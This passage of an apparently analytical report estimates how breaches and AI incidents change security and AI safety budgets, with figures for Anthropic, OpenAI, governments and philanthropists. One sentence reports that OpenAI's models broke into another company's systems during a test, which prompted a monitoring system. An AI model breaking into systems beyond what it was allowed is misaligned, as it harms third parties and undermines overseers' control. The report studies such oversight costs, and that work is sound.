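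The cases in the table can't show how often a breach leads to a law, because they are famous for having led to one. A fairer, though still informal, sample is eight of the best-known American breaches since 2013. Four (Target, Home Depot, Yahoo and Equifax) mainly exposed customers' data, and none of these led to a binding federal security rule within two years. The other four disrupted essential services or compromised national security. Three of them, SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Salt Typhoon, led to such a rule within two years. The fourth, the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, did not.

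With so few cases, a forecaster should choose estimates well away from 0% and 75%. Reasonable figures are 15% for a breach that mainly exposes personal data, 60% for one that disrupts essential services or threatens national security, and about 40% for a salient breach of unknown type.

The lag between a breach and a legal change depends mostly on who acts. Officials using existing powers have acted in three weeks to five months. A legislature with a bill already before it can act in four months. Congress, however, took ten months to pass the reporting law, and CISA has taken more than four years to write the rule. An ordinary regulation takes at least a year from proposal to adoption, and perhaps two or three from the breach. A forecaster can shorten these estimates if a usable draft and the power to impose it both exist before the incident.

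A duty only to disclose breaches probably adds 1% or 2% to the security budgets of the companies it covers. For a duty backed by very large fines, a reasonable estimate is 15% within three years at data-intensive companies. That estimate is well below the British hiring figures because job adverts measure recruitment rather than budgets, and because some of the increase may have had other causes. Protection is likely to grow by less than spending.

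If one new rule in four is of the stronger kind, a salient breach raises security budgets by an expected 2% across all the companies a new rule might cover. The breached company's own budget rises by an estimated 10%, but in an industry of 100 similar companies, that adds only 0.1% to total security spending. The legal route adds twenty times as much on average, although most of that comes from the one case in ten where a strong rule follows.

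The forecast also has to allow for repeal. Within five years, officials had weakened or withdrawn four of the five federal measures described here that did not need a new act of Congress. The exception is the SEC's disclosure rule. State notification laws have lasted much longer, and no state has repealed one.

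## Estimating how long the response lasts

A public breach probably raises a company's security budget by about 10%, but a forecaster also needs to know how much of that increase remains three years later. Few studies track anything close to a security budget for more than two or three years after a breach. There is better evidence on how quickly investors recover, and on how long people keep protecting themselves after floods and hurricanes.

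### Share prices

Investors' first reaction is brief. *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (Tosun, 2021) compared 58 large American companies that had been breached with 111 similar ones after the first public report of each breach. The breached companies' shares lost 0.88% relative to the others the day after the announcement, but Tosun found no significant loss over one, three or five years. Google searches about the attacks jumped in the week of the news and then fell back. The published version of the study by Akyildirim and colleagues reports a 0.24% fall the next day that reversed in about two weeks.

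Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), in *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches*, found a much longer effect. An investor who bought shares in breached companies and held them for a year earned 3.5% less than expected. Deposits also fell at breached banks, and sales fell at other breached companies.

Chance might explain the disagreement. The different horizons don't, because Tosun looked at one-year returns too. If companies' abnormal returns over a year have a standard deviation of 30%, the average for 58 companies has a standard error of about four percentage points, so Tosun's test would probably miss a true loss of 3.5%. The one-year estimate is also uncertain, since Maréchal and colleagues note that researchers recognise problems with measuring abnormal returns over long periods.

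Both findings could be right. Investors may react to the announcement at once, then a little more each time the company reports weak sales. A loss of 3.5% spread over 250 trading days is 0.014% a day, which no test of daily returns would detect. The sharp part of the fall matters less for budgets than its size suggests, because it is usually over before the next annual budget round.

### Company policy

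Changes in company policy seem to last longer. An earlier version of Tosun's study, written with Daniele Bianchi, covered 41 companies. Breached companies paid lower dividends and invested less in research and development up to five years later, according to a Warwick Business School press release about that version. The version with 58 companies has the same result.

Tosun examined no period longer than five years, so we can't tell from the five-year result when the effect ended. The study also estimates one average effect for each period, so a deep cut in the first two years could lower the five-year average even if spending had fully recovered by the third. These companies may also have been saving money, as the attacked companies in Garg's study did, without spending more on security.

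The press release also said that chief executives were more likely to get a pay rise after a breach. Tosun's figures may explain this claim, since pay at the breached companies stayed at around $11.5 million a year while pay at the comparison companies fell from $10 million to $8 million. Kamiya and colleagues found smaller bonuses after an attack, but neither study suggests that a breach gives chief executives a lasting financial reason to protect the security budget.

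### Local government budgets

American towns and counties publish their budgets, so researchers can observe their spending directly. Jensen and Paine (2023), in *Municipal Cyber Risk*, studied 153 ransomware attacks on local governments between 2013 and 2020. They matched each victim with a similar government and collected the IT budgets by hand from official websites. After an attack, IT's share of total spending rose by 0.23 percentage points. Most of these governments spend 1% to 4% of their budgets on IT, so this was a relative increase of roughly 6% to 23%.

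Some of that money probably went to repairs. In May 2019, ransomware took most of Baltimore's servers offline. Carrier Management (2019) reports that this was the city's second attack in 15 months. Baltimore refused to pay a ransom of about $76,000, took until September to recover, and spent $10 million on IT recovery alone.

Jensen and Paine also found that governments with lower IT spending were more likely to suffer an attack. Some victims may therefore have raised their spending to catch up with other governments even without an attack.

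The larger difficulty for a forecaster is that 0.23 points is an average over the whole period after the attack. If that period were four years, a permanent rise of 0.23 points would produce this average, but so would a rise of 0.92 points that lasted one year and then disappeared. A before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish the two. The ransomware study by Hajizada and colleagues has the same limitation.

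Bond yields give indirect evidence of how long the response lasts. Yields on the attacked governments' bonds hardly moved at first, then fell gradually by about 0.13 percentage points over 24 months. Jensen and Paine argue that investors saw less risk of another attack because of the extra IT spending. If so, the improvement lasted into the second year.

Other researchers have found that attacks make borrowing more expensive, though. Filippo Curti and colleagues studied more than 1,000 attacks on public bodies and found that yields on new bonds rose by 0.10 to 0.13 percentage points after a data breach, according to Brookings' *What cyberattacks do to municipal issuers' borrowing costs*. Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues (2023) found that attacks reported in the media raised counties' borrowing costs, and that the counties drew on their cash and cut some investments. Lenders may react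 differently to ransomware and stolen data, but the evidence on bond yields is too disputed to show that security spending lasted.

Curti and colleagues also found that government spending rose by up to 5%, according to *City Hall Has Been Hacked!*, Scherbina's (2024) conference discussion of their paper. A 5% rise would exceed the entire IT budget of most governments in Jensen and Paine's data, so very little of it could be new protection. The Chicago Fed names remediation as the likely reason for the higher borrowing costs, which would make the extra spending mostly temporary.

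### Floods and hurricanes

Two studies of natural disasters show how a response fades from one period to the next. The comparison with security spending is only an analogy, but the disaster data are much better.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, counted flood insurance policies per person in 10,841 American communities between 1990 and 2007. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy this insurance, and its price does not rise after a flood. Policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood and were 9% above their starting level a year later. They then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

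People who took the whole flood record into account would not behave this way. Suppose two towns each had five floods in 50 years, then one flooded again right away and neither flooded for the rest of the next decade. That town has now had six floods in 60 years and the other five, so it still looks 20% riskier and its residents should still be buying more insurance. Gallagher found that a model in which people give old floods less weight fits the data better. If each year counts for 80% as much as the year after it, a flood loses half its influence in about three years.

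Communities may also forget floods because the people who remember them move away. Insurance rose by the same amount in growing and shrinking communities, but then fell quickly in the growing ones and stayed high in the shrinking ones. That would make sense if newcomers knew little about past floods. However, Gallagher found no significant difference between counties with high and low rates of arrival, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

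Communities that did not flood but shared a television market with one that did also bought more insurance. Their increase was about 3%, a third of the increase in flooded communities, and it lasted for at least five years. The increase was no larger when the flooded area had a flood history similar to their own, which suggests that people reacted to the news without considering how relevant it was to them.

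Company managers forget faster, at least about hurricanes. In *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) studied 11,948 American companies and 15 major hurricanes between 1989 and 2008. They used quarterly accounts to compare the cash holdings of companies headquartered just outside the disaster area with those of companies farther away.

The nearby companies' cash holdings rose by 0.68% of total assets in the quarter of the hurricane, and the increase reached 1.16% two quarters later. It fell to 0.59% by the fourth quarter and 0.42% by the sixth, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero by the seventh quarter and after. The chance of another hurricane did not change during this time. At the peak, the average company held an extra $15 million against an expected loss of roughly $1 million.

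Learning is a poor explanation for this pattern, because a manager who had discovered a real risk would have kept the cash. The reaction also weakened with experience, as companies built up cash after the first two nearby hurricanes but not after later ones.

The companies that built up cash in the hurricane study resemble companies that hear about a breach elsewhere, since none had headquarters in the disaster area. The flooded communities are more like breached companies. Neither comparison is exact. A company can run down its cash within weeks, whereas cutting security means laying off staff or removing software. The risk of floods and hurricanes was also stable over the periods studied, while attacks on computer systems have become more common, which gives companies a better reason to keep spending.

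### Calculating a half-life

If the extra spending fades at a constant rate, its half-life h gives its size after t years:

extra spending after t years = initial extra spending × (1/2)^(t/h)

If a breach raises the budget by 20% and the increase has a two-year half-life, 10% remains after two years, 5% after four and 2.5% after six. The total extra spending over all years is the initial rise multiplied by the half-life in years and divided by 0.693, which here is about 58% of one year's budget. Doubling the half-life to four years doubles the total, so an error in the half-life matters as much as the same percentage error in the initial rise.

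A forecaster with two measurements can work backwards:

h = 0.693 × t / ln(first measurement / later measurement)

If the extra spending was 20% at first and 12% three years later, its half-life is about 4.1 years. This estimate is sensitive to small errors, and studies of breaches rarely measure anything to within four percentage points. If the later figure were 8%, the half-life would be 2.3 years, and at 16% it would be 9.3 years.

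The same reasoning gives a rough figure for floods. In Gallagher's longer dataset, the standard error in the year of a flood was 1.2 points, so an effect would stop being significant below about 2.4%. A fall from 9% to 2.4% in the eight years after the peak implies a half-life of about four years. For hurricanes, the extra cash had roughly halved two quarters after its peak, though it rose slightly in the next quarter before falling again.

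| Response | Size | Estimated half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in share price after a breach (Akyildirim and colleagues) | 0.24% | About a week |
| Extra cash at companies near a hurricane (Dessaint and Matray) | 1.16% of assets at its peak | 6 to 12 months |
| Extra insurance in flooded communities (Gallagher) | 9% at its peak | About 4 years |
| Rise in IT's share of local government spending (Jensen and Paine) | 0.23 points on average | Unknown |
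| Extra security functions after ransomware (Hajizada and colleagues) | 24% after two to three years | Unknown, probably over a year |

The last row helps rule out a very fast decline. If the response had a half-life of one year and a 24% increase remained after two and a half years, the attack must have initially raised coverage by about 136%. The average victim would have gone from fewer than two of the five security functions to about four, then dropped half of them, which is hard to believe. With a three-year half-life, the initial rise would have been about 43%, which is large but possible for organisations that began with so little. Given the margin of error on the 24%, the initial rise could have been smaller in both cases.

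A single half-life can still mislead over long periods, because part of the increase may be permanent. Suppose a breach raises a budget by 10%, of which four percentage points are permanent and the other six halve every year. After two years the budget is still 5.5% above its original level, which looks like a half-life of 2.3 years. At that rate the increase would shrink to 0.5% after ten years, but the true figure is about 4%.

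### What makes a rise last

A response can fade without anyone cutting the budget. If average budgets grow by 5% a year, a company that raises its security spending by 10% after a breach and then freezes it will be back level with the average in about two years. In the IANS survey, more than half of organisations had no budget increase in 2025 or 2026, so such freezes must be common.

Staff and contracts slow the decline in different ways. A new security analyst's salary stays in the budget each year until someone cuts the post, though a manager can quietly leave it empty when the analyst resigns. A three-year software contract holds spending steady until it expires, when the whole amount comes up for review and the extra spending may drop suddenly. Gallagher suggests deliberately using a similar commitment, flood insurance that runs for several years or renews automatically, to keep homeowners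 covered after the memory of the flood fades.

A legal duty can keep spending up for as long as officials enforce it. A board committee can have a similar effect if the head of security reports to it regularly, because someone then has to explain a cut. Kamiya and colleagues found that boards became more likely to monitor risk after an attack, but did not establish whether they were still doing so years later.

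Jensen and Paine found that the more debt a local government had, the less it raised IT's share of spending after an attack. The increase was concentrated in counties where many residents moved in or out, which Jensen and Paine interpret as a sign that inattentive voters had let IT spending fall too low. It was also larger where there were more local newspapers. A scare can therefore produce the largest increase where residents are least likely to remember it, unless someone keeps reporting on the subject.

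For a company's own breach, a reasonable estimate of the half-life is three years, with a range of one to six. A 10% rise would then shrink to 5% after three years, and the extra spending would eventually total about 43% of one year's budget. For companies that only hear about a breach elsewhere, one year is more plausible, with a range of six months to four years. The hurricane study supports the short end of that range, and the insurance bought in towns where people saw floods only on television supports the long end. Spending that a law requires should instead last until officials repeal the law or stop enforcing it.

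## Setting the baseline for AI safety spending

A forecaster needs a baseline budget before applying a 10% rise or a three-year half-life to AI safety spending. Nobody publishes a reliable total, so the forecaster has to add up spending by governments, philanthropists, companies that use AI, and the companies that develop the most advanced models. The developers almost certainly spend the most.

### What developers disclose

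The most useful figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI used about 12%, though the two shares may overlap because AI agents can also run safety experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes how the company tracks its use of computing power.

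A single week is a weak basis for an annual figure. If safety work uses $6 million of compute in a week when all research uses $100 million, its share is 6%. If a new training run then raises the total to $150 million, that share drops to 4% even though safety work uses as much compute as before. Anthropic also chose what to measure and when to publish it. But it plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, and compute should be easier to check than most things. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

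Converting the 6% into dollars requires Anthropic's accounts. In October the company filed a Form S-1, the document an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third quarter added nearly $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the fourth quarter costs at least as much, the year's total will be about $30 billion.

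Some of that compute serves customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so research was 60% of the total. Research's share has probably fallen since, because revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while compute costs rose less than fourfold. If it is now half, Anthropic will spend about $15 billion on research compute in 2026, and 6% of that is $900 million.

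The filing doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping the figure there. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI, but this duty doesn't set a budget. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the document plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to sacrifice for safety. Companies write these filings to sell shares, so its wording may reflect the intended readers more than the budget.

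Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026. According to figures Epoch AI extracted from their listing documents, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million in the first six. Even if both spent 6% of that on safety, the combined amount would be less than $20 million, so leaving out developers of this size makes little difference to a global total.

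The best recent figure for OpenAI covers one safeguard, a monitoring system it began running on its riskiest work in August 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. According to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the 20% applies only to the work the system covers. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research and the system covers a tenth of the research, monitoring would cost $500 million a year. If it covers half the research, monitoring would cost $2.5 billion, far more than Anthropic's estimated $900 million for all its safety research compute.

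### Headcount, publications and an old pledge

Estimating spending from headcount avoids having to value compute. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough count in March and concluded that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds 300 to 400 passengers. Assuming $1 million per person in salary, shares and other costs, that many safety staff would cost $300 million to $400 million a year.

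A headcount of safety staff leaves out the compute they use, which may cost several times as much as the staff themselves. It also leaves out outside testers and engineers who spend part of their time on safety. A headcount is probably a better measure of whether a company is building expertise than of what it spends.

Published research is easier to count than spending, though harder to interpret. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used an AI model to classify each as safety work or not based on its title. The safety share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

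Readers soon found reasons to doubt the comparison. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate site that the count did not include, and DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main models. The more serious objection is that companies keep secret most of the research that improves their best models. Suppose a company finishes 100 projects, ten of them on safety. If it publishes eight of the safety projects and eight of the other 90, half of its publications will be about safety, five times the true share. That published share could also change because the company changed what it keeps secret, even if its priorities stayed the same.

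A pledge can be as misleading a measure of safety spending as a publication count. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to superalignment, its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023, though many readers remembered it as 20% of all OpenAI's compute.

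The difference soon became large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the pledge meant a fifth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, it covered 20,000 chips, which is 5% of the total at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025. The pledged amount could be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.

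OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, said when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute, and *Fortune* reported that month that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. A forecaster reading a new pledge should therefore find out what total the percentage applies to, when the company measures that total, and who can check that the compute was delivered. Forecasters shouldn't count a pledge as spending until someone can confirm delivery.

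### How the definition changes the total

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute. They would count any work that improves a model's abilities as capabilities research, even if it also makes the model safer. Research with minimal effects on capabilities would have its own category, and so would the systems that check customers' requests for misuse.

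In their sample disclosure, which uses illustrative percentages, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute, other research 4% and misuse checks 4%. Customers and idle chips account for the rest. A strict count of safety compute would include only the 4% for other research, and adding misuse checks would raise it to 8%.

The following table applies increasingly broad definitions of safety spending to Anthropic in 2026. It treats the 6% as alignment research and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can and will do. If the 6% already includes work on misuse, the first row is too high. Anthropic's operating costs should be nearly $50 billion this year, based on about $15 billion in the third quarter and the $17 billion implied by its revenue and operating loss for the first half.

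| What counts as safety | Assumption behind the addition | Running total | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and evaluations | 6% of research compute, plus 200 staff at $1 million each | $1.1 billion | 2% |
| Also safeguards against misuse | 2% of all compute, half the share in Dean and Larsen's example | $1.7 billion | 3% |
| Also the security of model weights | 0.75% of revenue | $2.1 billion | 4% |
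| Also training that improves the product | A fifth of research compute | $5.1 billion | 10% |

Of these assumptions, only the 6% comes from a disclosure by Anthropic. The security figure uses the ratio of security spending to revenue from the survey of retail and hospitality companies described earlier. Anthropic may well spend a larger share because it has more determined attackers than a hotel chain, though some of its security budget protects things other than model weights. The one-fifth in the last row is a guess, and a developer could defend almost any number there.

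The widest definition gives a total nearly five times that of the narrowest, even though the underlying spending is the same. The baseline here includes the first two rows, because monitoring and safeguards against misuse directly prevent harm. It excludes securing model weights, which belongs in a security budget, and training that the company would pay for anyway.

Auditors may struggle to check even a well-defined share. Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error in a compute disclosure to about 6%. That would be enough to tell whether a company had cut its capabilities research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth. But if the error is six percentage points of total compute, it exceeds all the safety research in their example. They suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, so that readers could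 see what the company had put there.

The share also depends on where additional safety compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take it from either customers or capabilities research. In Dean and Larsen's example, doubling safety research from 4% to 8% of all compute would raise its share of research compute from 6% to 11% if the compute came from customers, and to 12% if it came from capabilities research. These shares are nearly the same, but only taking compute from capabilities research slows the development of more powerful models. A forecaster therefore needs the amounts of compute used for safety and for capabilities research to tell whether safety is gaining.

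### Governments, philanthropists and companies that use AI

Government institutes have small budgets by comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research, has about £66 million (roughly $90 million) a year. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Union's AI Office started with about €46.5 million, but only part of that pays for safety because the office also enforces the EU's AI law and promotes the use of AI.

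These budgets add up to about $150 million, and some are two years old. An estimate of $200 million for 2026 allows for growth, smaller institutes and research grants. That is about 0.02% of the nearly $1 trillion that Epoch AI estimates companies are investing in AI chips and data centres this year. The $200 million figure understates what the institutes can do, because developers give them access to unreleased models and the British institute can use publicly funded supercomputers.

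Philanthropy is harder to add up, since donors use different categories and often commit money in one year for a charity to spend over several. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Many of the precise totals online for both come from web pages written by AI or compiled by volunteers, and some mix lifetime and annual giving. A reasonable estimate for all donors is $200 million a year, with a range of $100 million to $500 million.

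The upper end of that range allows for new donors. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that it would commit $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience". It did not say when it would spend the money or how much would go to each. Counting even a tenth of it as this year's safety spending would repeat the mistake people made with the superalignment pledge.

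Companies that use AI could be spending more on AI safety than governments and philanthropists combined. They test models before relying on them, check chatbots' answers and monitor what employees type into AI tools. Little of this has its own budget line. IDC forecast global security spending of $308 billion for 2026. If between 0.3% and 1% of that pays for controlling the companies' own AI systems, they spend about $900 million to $3.1 billion. Security teams' growing spending on AI agents doesn't belong in this total, because most of those agents defend against hackers.

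### Growth in the amount and in the share

Safety spending at the leading developers has probably grown very fast, because their overall spending has. Compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You. But nobody has published the share that goes to safety for two comparable dates, so the growth in safety spending cannot be measured. The next table shows how much that growth depends on the safety share, using Anthropic's research compute spending of $4.1 billion in 2025 and an estimated $15 billion in 2026.

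| Safety share in 2025, if it was | Safety compute in 2025 | Safety compute in 2026, at 6% | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $123 million | $900 million | 7.3 times |
| 6% | $246 million | $900 million | 3.7 times |
| 12% | $492 million | $900 million | 1.8 times |

In the last row, Anthropic spends an additional $408 million on safety, but safety's share of research compute spending halves because less than four cents of each additional dollar goes to safety.

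The evidence on how the safety share changed is mixed. OpenAI's new monitoring must have raised its share, at least for the work covered. Finke's count suggests that Anthropic's share fell, but this is weak evidence because the count omits Anthropic's separate safety site. Given such limited evidence, the best central assumption is that the share held steady in 2026, so developers' safety spending roughly tripled along with their compute. Spending would have doubled if the share fell by a third and grown fivefold if it rose by two-thirds.

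Safety spending can also grow faster than the work it pays for. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip has risen by about 30% this year. At those prices, a developer that tripled its spending on safety compute would get only about 2.3 times as many chip-hours, though newer chips do more in each hour.

Nothing outside the developers seems to be growing this quickly. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that received £100 million in 2023, so its budget has grown modestly at most. The largest technology companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. If safety spending by governments and donors grows by 20% a year while developers' spending triples, the developers will soon account for almost all of the total, and a forecast will depend much more on their budgets than on published government budgets.

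This growth makes the effect of an incident much harder to detect than it is in security data. A typical security budget grows by about 5% a year, so an additional 10% after a breach stands out. In a safety budget that is tripling anyway, the same 10% would raise $300 million to $330 million, and a small error in the assumed growth rate could hide the increase completely.

### Three baselines for 2026

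Anthropic and OpenAI will spend about $80 billion on compute between them in 2026. At the end of 2025, the AI divisions of Google and Meta, together with Elon Musk's company xAI, had somewhat more chips than the two of them, by Epoch AI's rough estimates. But Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing faster. If the other three now spend about as much as they do, all five spend $160 billion. The baselines for developers then depend on these assumptions:

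| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research as a share of compute | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Safety as a share of research compute at Anthropic | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Safety as a share of research compute elsewhere | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Safeguards and monitoring as a share of all compute | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| Safety staff | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |

The central case assumes that the other developers' share is half of Anthropic's, because Anthropic markets itself as the safety-focused company and a company with an embarrassingly low figure has less reason to publish it. The low case treats Anthropic as an exception and assumes that a cheap, small model does most of the checking for misuse. The high case assumes that the other developers match Anthropic and that monitoring like OpenAI's spreads to much more of the industry's work.

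| Payer | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | $2.2 billion | $6.6 billion | $13.2 billion |
| Governments | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Philanthropists | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Companies that use AI | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Total | $2.7 billion | $7.9 billion | $17.2 billion |

Safeguards and monitoring make up about half of the central estimate for developers, and this is the half with the weakest evidence. The high total is more than six times the low one, so a forecast in dollars will have a large error even before any assumptions about incidents are added. Forecasting the percentage change at a named developer, under a fixed definition, avoids most of that error. One more disclosure would narrow the range considerably, especially if OpenAI or Google published its safety share in the same form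 as Anthropic.

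## Checking how companies and lawmakers have responded to AI incidents

No AI developer has published what it spent on safety before and after an accident, so researchers can't compare AI companies as they have compared breached and unbreached firms. But they can observe things that should change with the budget, such as what companies tell investors, how share prices move and what happens to the product. They can also trace which incidents led to laws.

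### Company filings

Companies listed in the United States have to describe their material risks in regular filings. If an incident changes a company's view of its risks, the next filing should reflect it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested this with 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They sorted both into 24 types of risk, using an AI model whose labels agreed closely with a human's. For 1,901 incidents, they could check the company's filings from before and after the incident.

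| When the company's filings mentioned that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Incidents rarely changed what companies wrote in their filings. For 1,049 incidents, the filings had not previously mentioned that type of risk, and companies added it afterwards in only 9% of cases. That figure probably overstates the effect of the incidents, because nearly two-thirds of the additions followed incidents in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding AI risks of many kinds. Where filings already covered the risk, companies usually left the passage alone or changed it only in general terms. 23 incidents, about 1% of all incidents, led to a revision that named the technology, product or harm involved.

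A company may have responded to an incident even if its filings didn't change. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant risk in 93% of its incidents, mostly by warning about accidents involving driver assistance, so it had little to add after another crash. A company can also fix a fault without telling investors. The filings are better evidence of which harms companies expect to pay for than of how they responded.

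Company filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. To check whether this gap could be chance, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed 29% of the harms to society in advance, compared with 1% in the real data. The likely reason is that these harms are externalities. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm can complain or sue, but hardly anyone can sue over a worse-informed public. However, the study did not measure costs, so some companies may have faced a financial risk and failed to disclose it.

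Disclosure has improved a lot, though individual incidents contributed little to the change. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and companies added several types of risk to their filings at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release. Some of the new text may be symbolic. Earlier research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that cybersecurity warnings became less closely related to later breaches after the SEC's 2011 guidance, because companies began to include them regardless of their actual exposure.

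These data also leave out most of the companies that matter for AI safety spending. About three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the four-day rule for reporting material breaches also cover AI incidents. But the SEC has declined to write rules specific to AI, and its rules wouldn't apply to private companies anyway.

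### Share prices

Investors seem to react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk, a finding Allmendinger and colleagues attribute to Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026). Investors may have already factored the disclosed risk into the share price. But Alphabet and Microsoft are among the companies that disclose the most AI risks, and they are so large that one chatbot error could hardly move their shares. A comparison that did not adjust for company size would attribute some of the effect of size to disclosure.

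*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports the largest loss, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% across only five firms. That is many times the typical loss after a breach. If three of the firms had lost 1% each, the other two would have had to lose about 51% each to produce that average. A company whose shares fall that far is usually in serious trouble for more than one reason, and the study also found that the affected firms had a higher risk of bankruptcy. The 21% figure is therefore too unreliable to use in a forecast. Shares across the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, which is much closer to what researchers have found for breaches.

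Even a large fall in a company's share price may give it no reason to spend more on safety. In 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in a promotional video. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts this as the most significant financial loss among the chatbot failures it reviews. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) connects the loss with criticism of Alphabet's technical readiness. Investors who feared that Alphabet was falling behind its competitors would have wanted it to improve its chatbot quickly.

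Share prices can also react to a warning. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) treats ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as news that made the dangers of AI more obvious to investors. It compares companies by ESG rating, a score of how well they manage environmental, social and governance risks. Over about two weeks, the lowest-rated fifth had an abnormal return of −2.9% and the highest-rated fifth about +1.0%. The ratings, especially those for data privacy and security, mattered more at companies with greater exposure to AI. Low-rated companies lagged again in November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

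The study excludes technology companies, so it concerns the risk of using AI, not of developing it. It also measures every company over the same two weeks, so anything else that hurt low-rated companies in early December 2022 would look like fear of AI. The breach studies mostly avoid this problem. The Altman episode adds only one more independent date.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether shares that are more sensitive to news about AI risk earn higher average returns over the longer term. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 into topics, matched the topics to categories of risk, and measured how each share moved when a category received unexpectedly heavy coverage. Only the misinformation category had a reliable effect. The shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive after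 standard adjustments, or roughly 6% to 7% a year.

The label "misinformation" may be misleading, though. That category's largest peaks came mainly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, and Shen suggests that investors were responding to uncertainty about regulation. The study produced no usable news measure for system failures, so it can't show whether investors care about the accidents that safety teams try to prevent.

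### Restricting the product

Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed chatbot failures and found that 69% led to no operational change, 19% to a patch and 12% to a complete shutdown. Companies therefore shut the system down in nearly two-fifths of the cases where they acted. Many of the failures were more embarrassing than dangerous, and some companies may have made repairs without announcing them.

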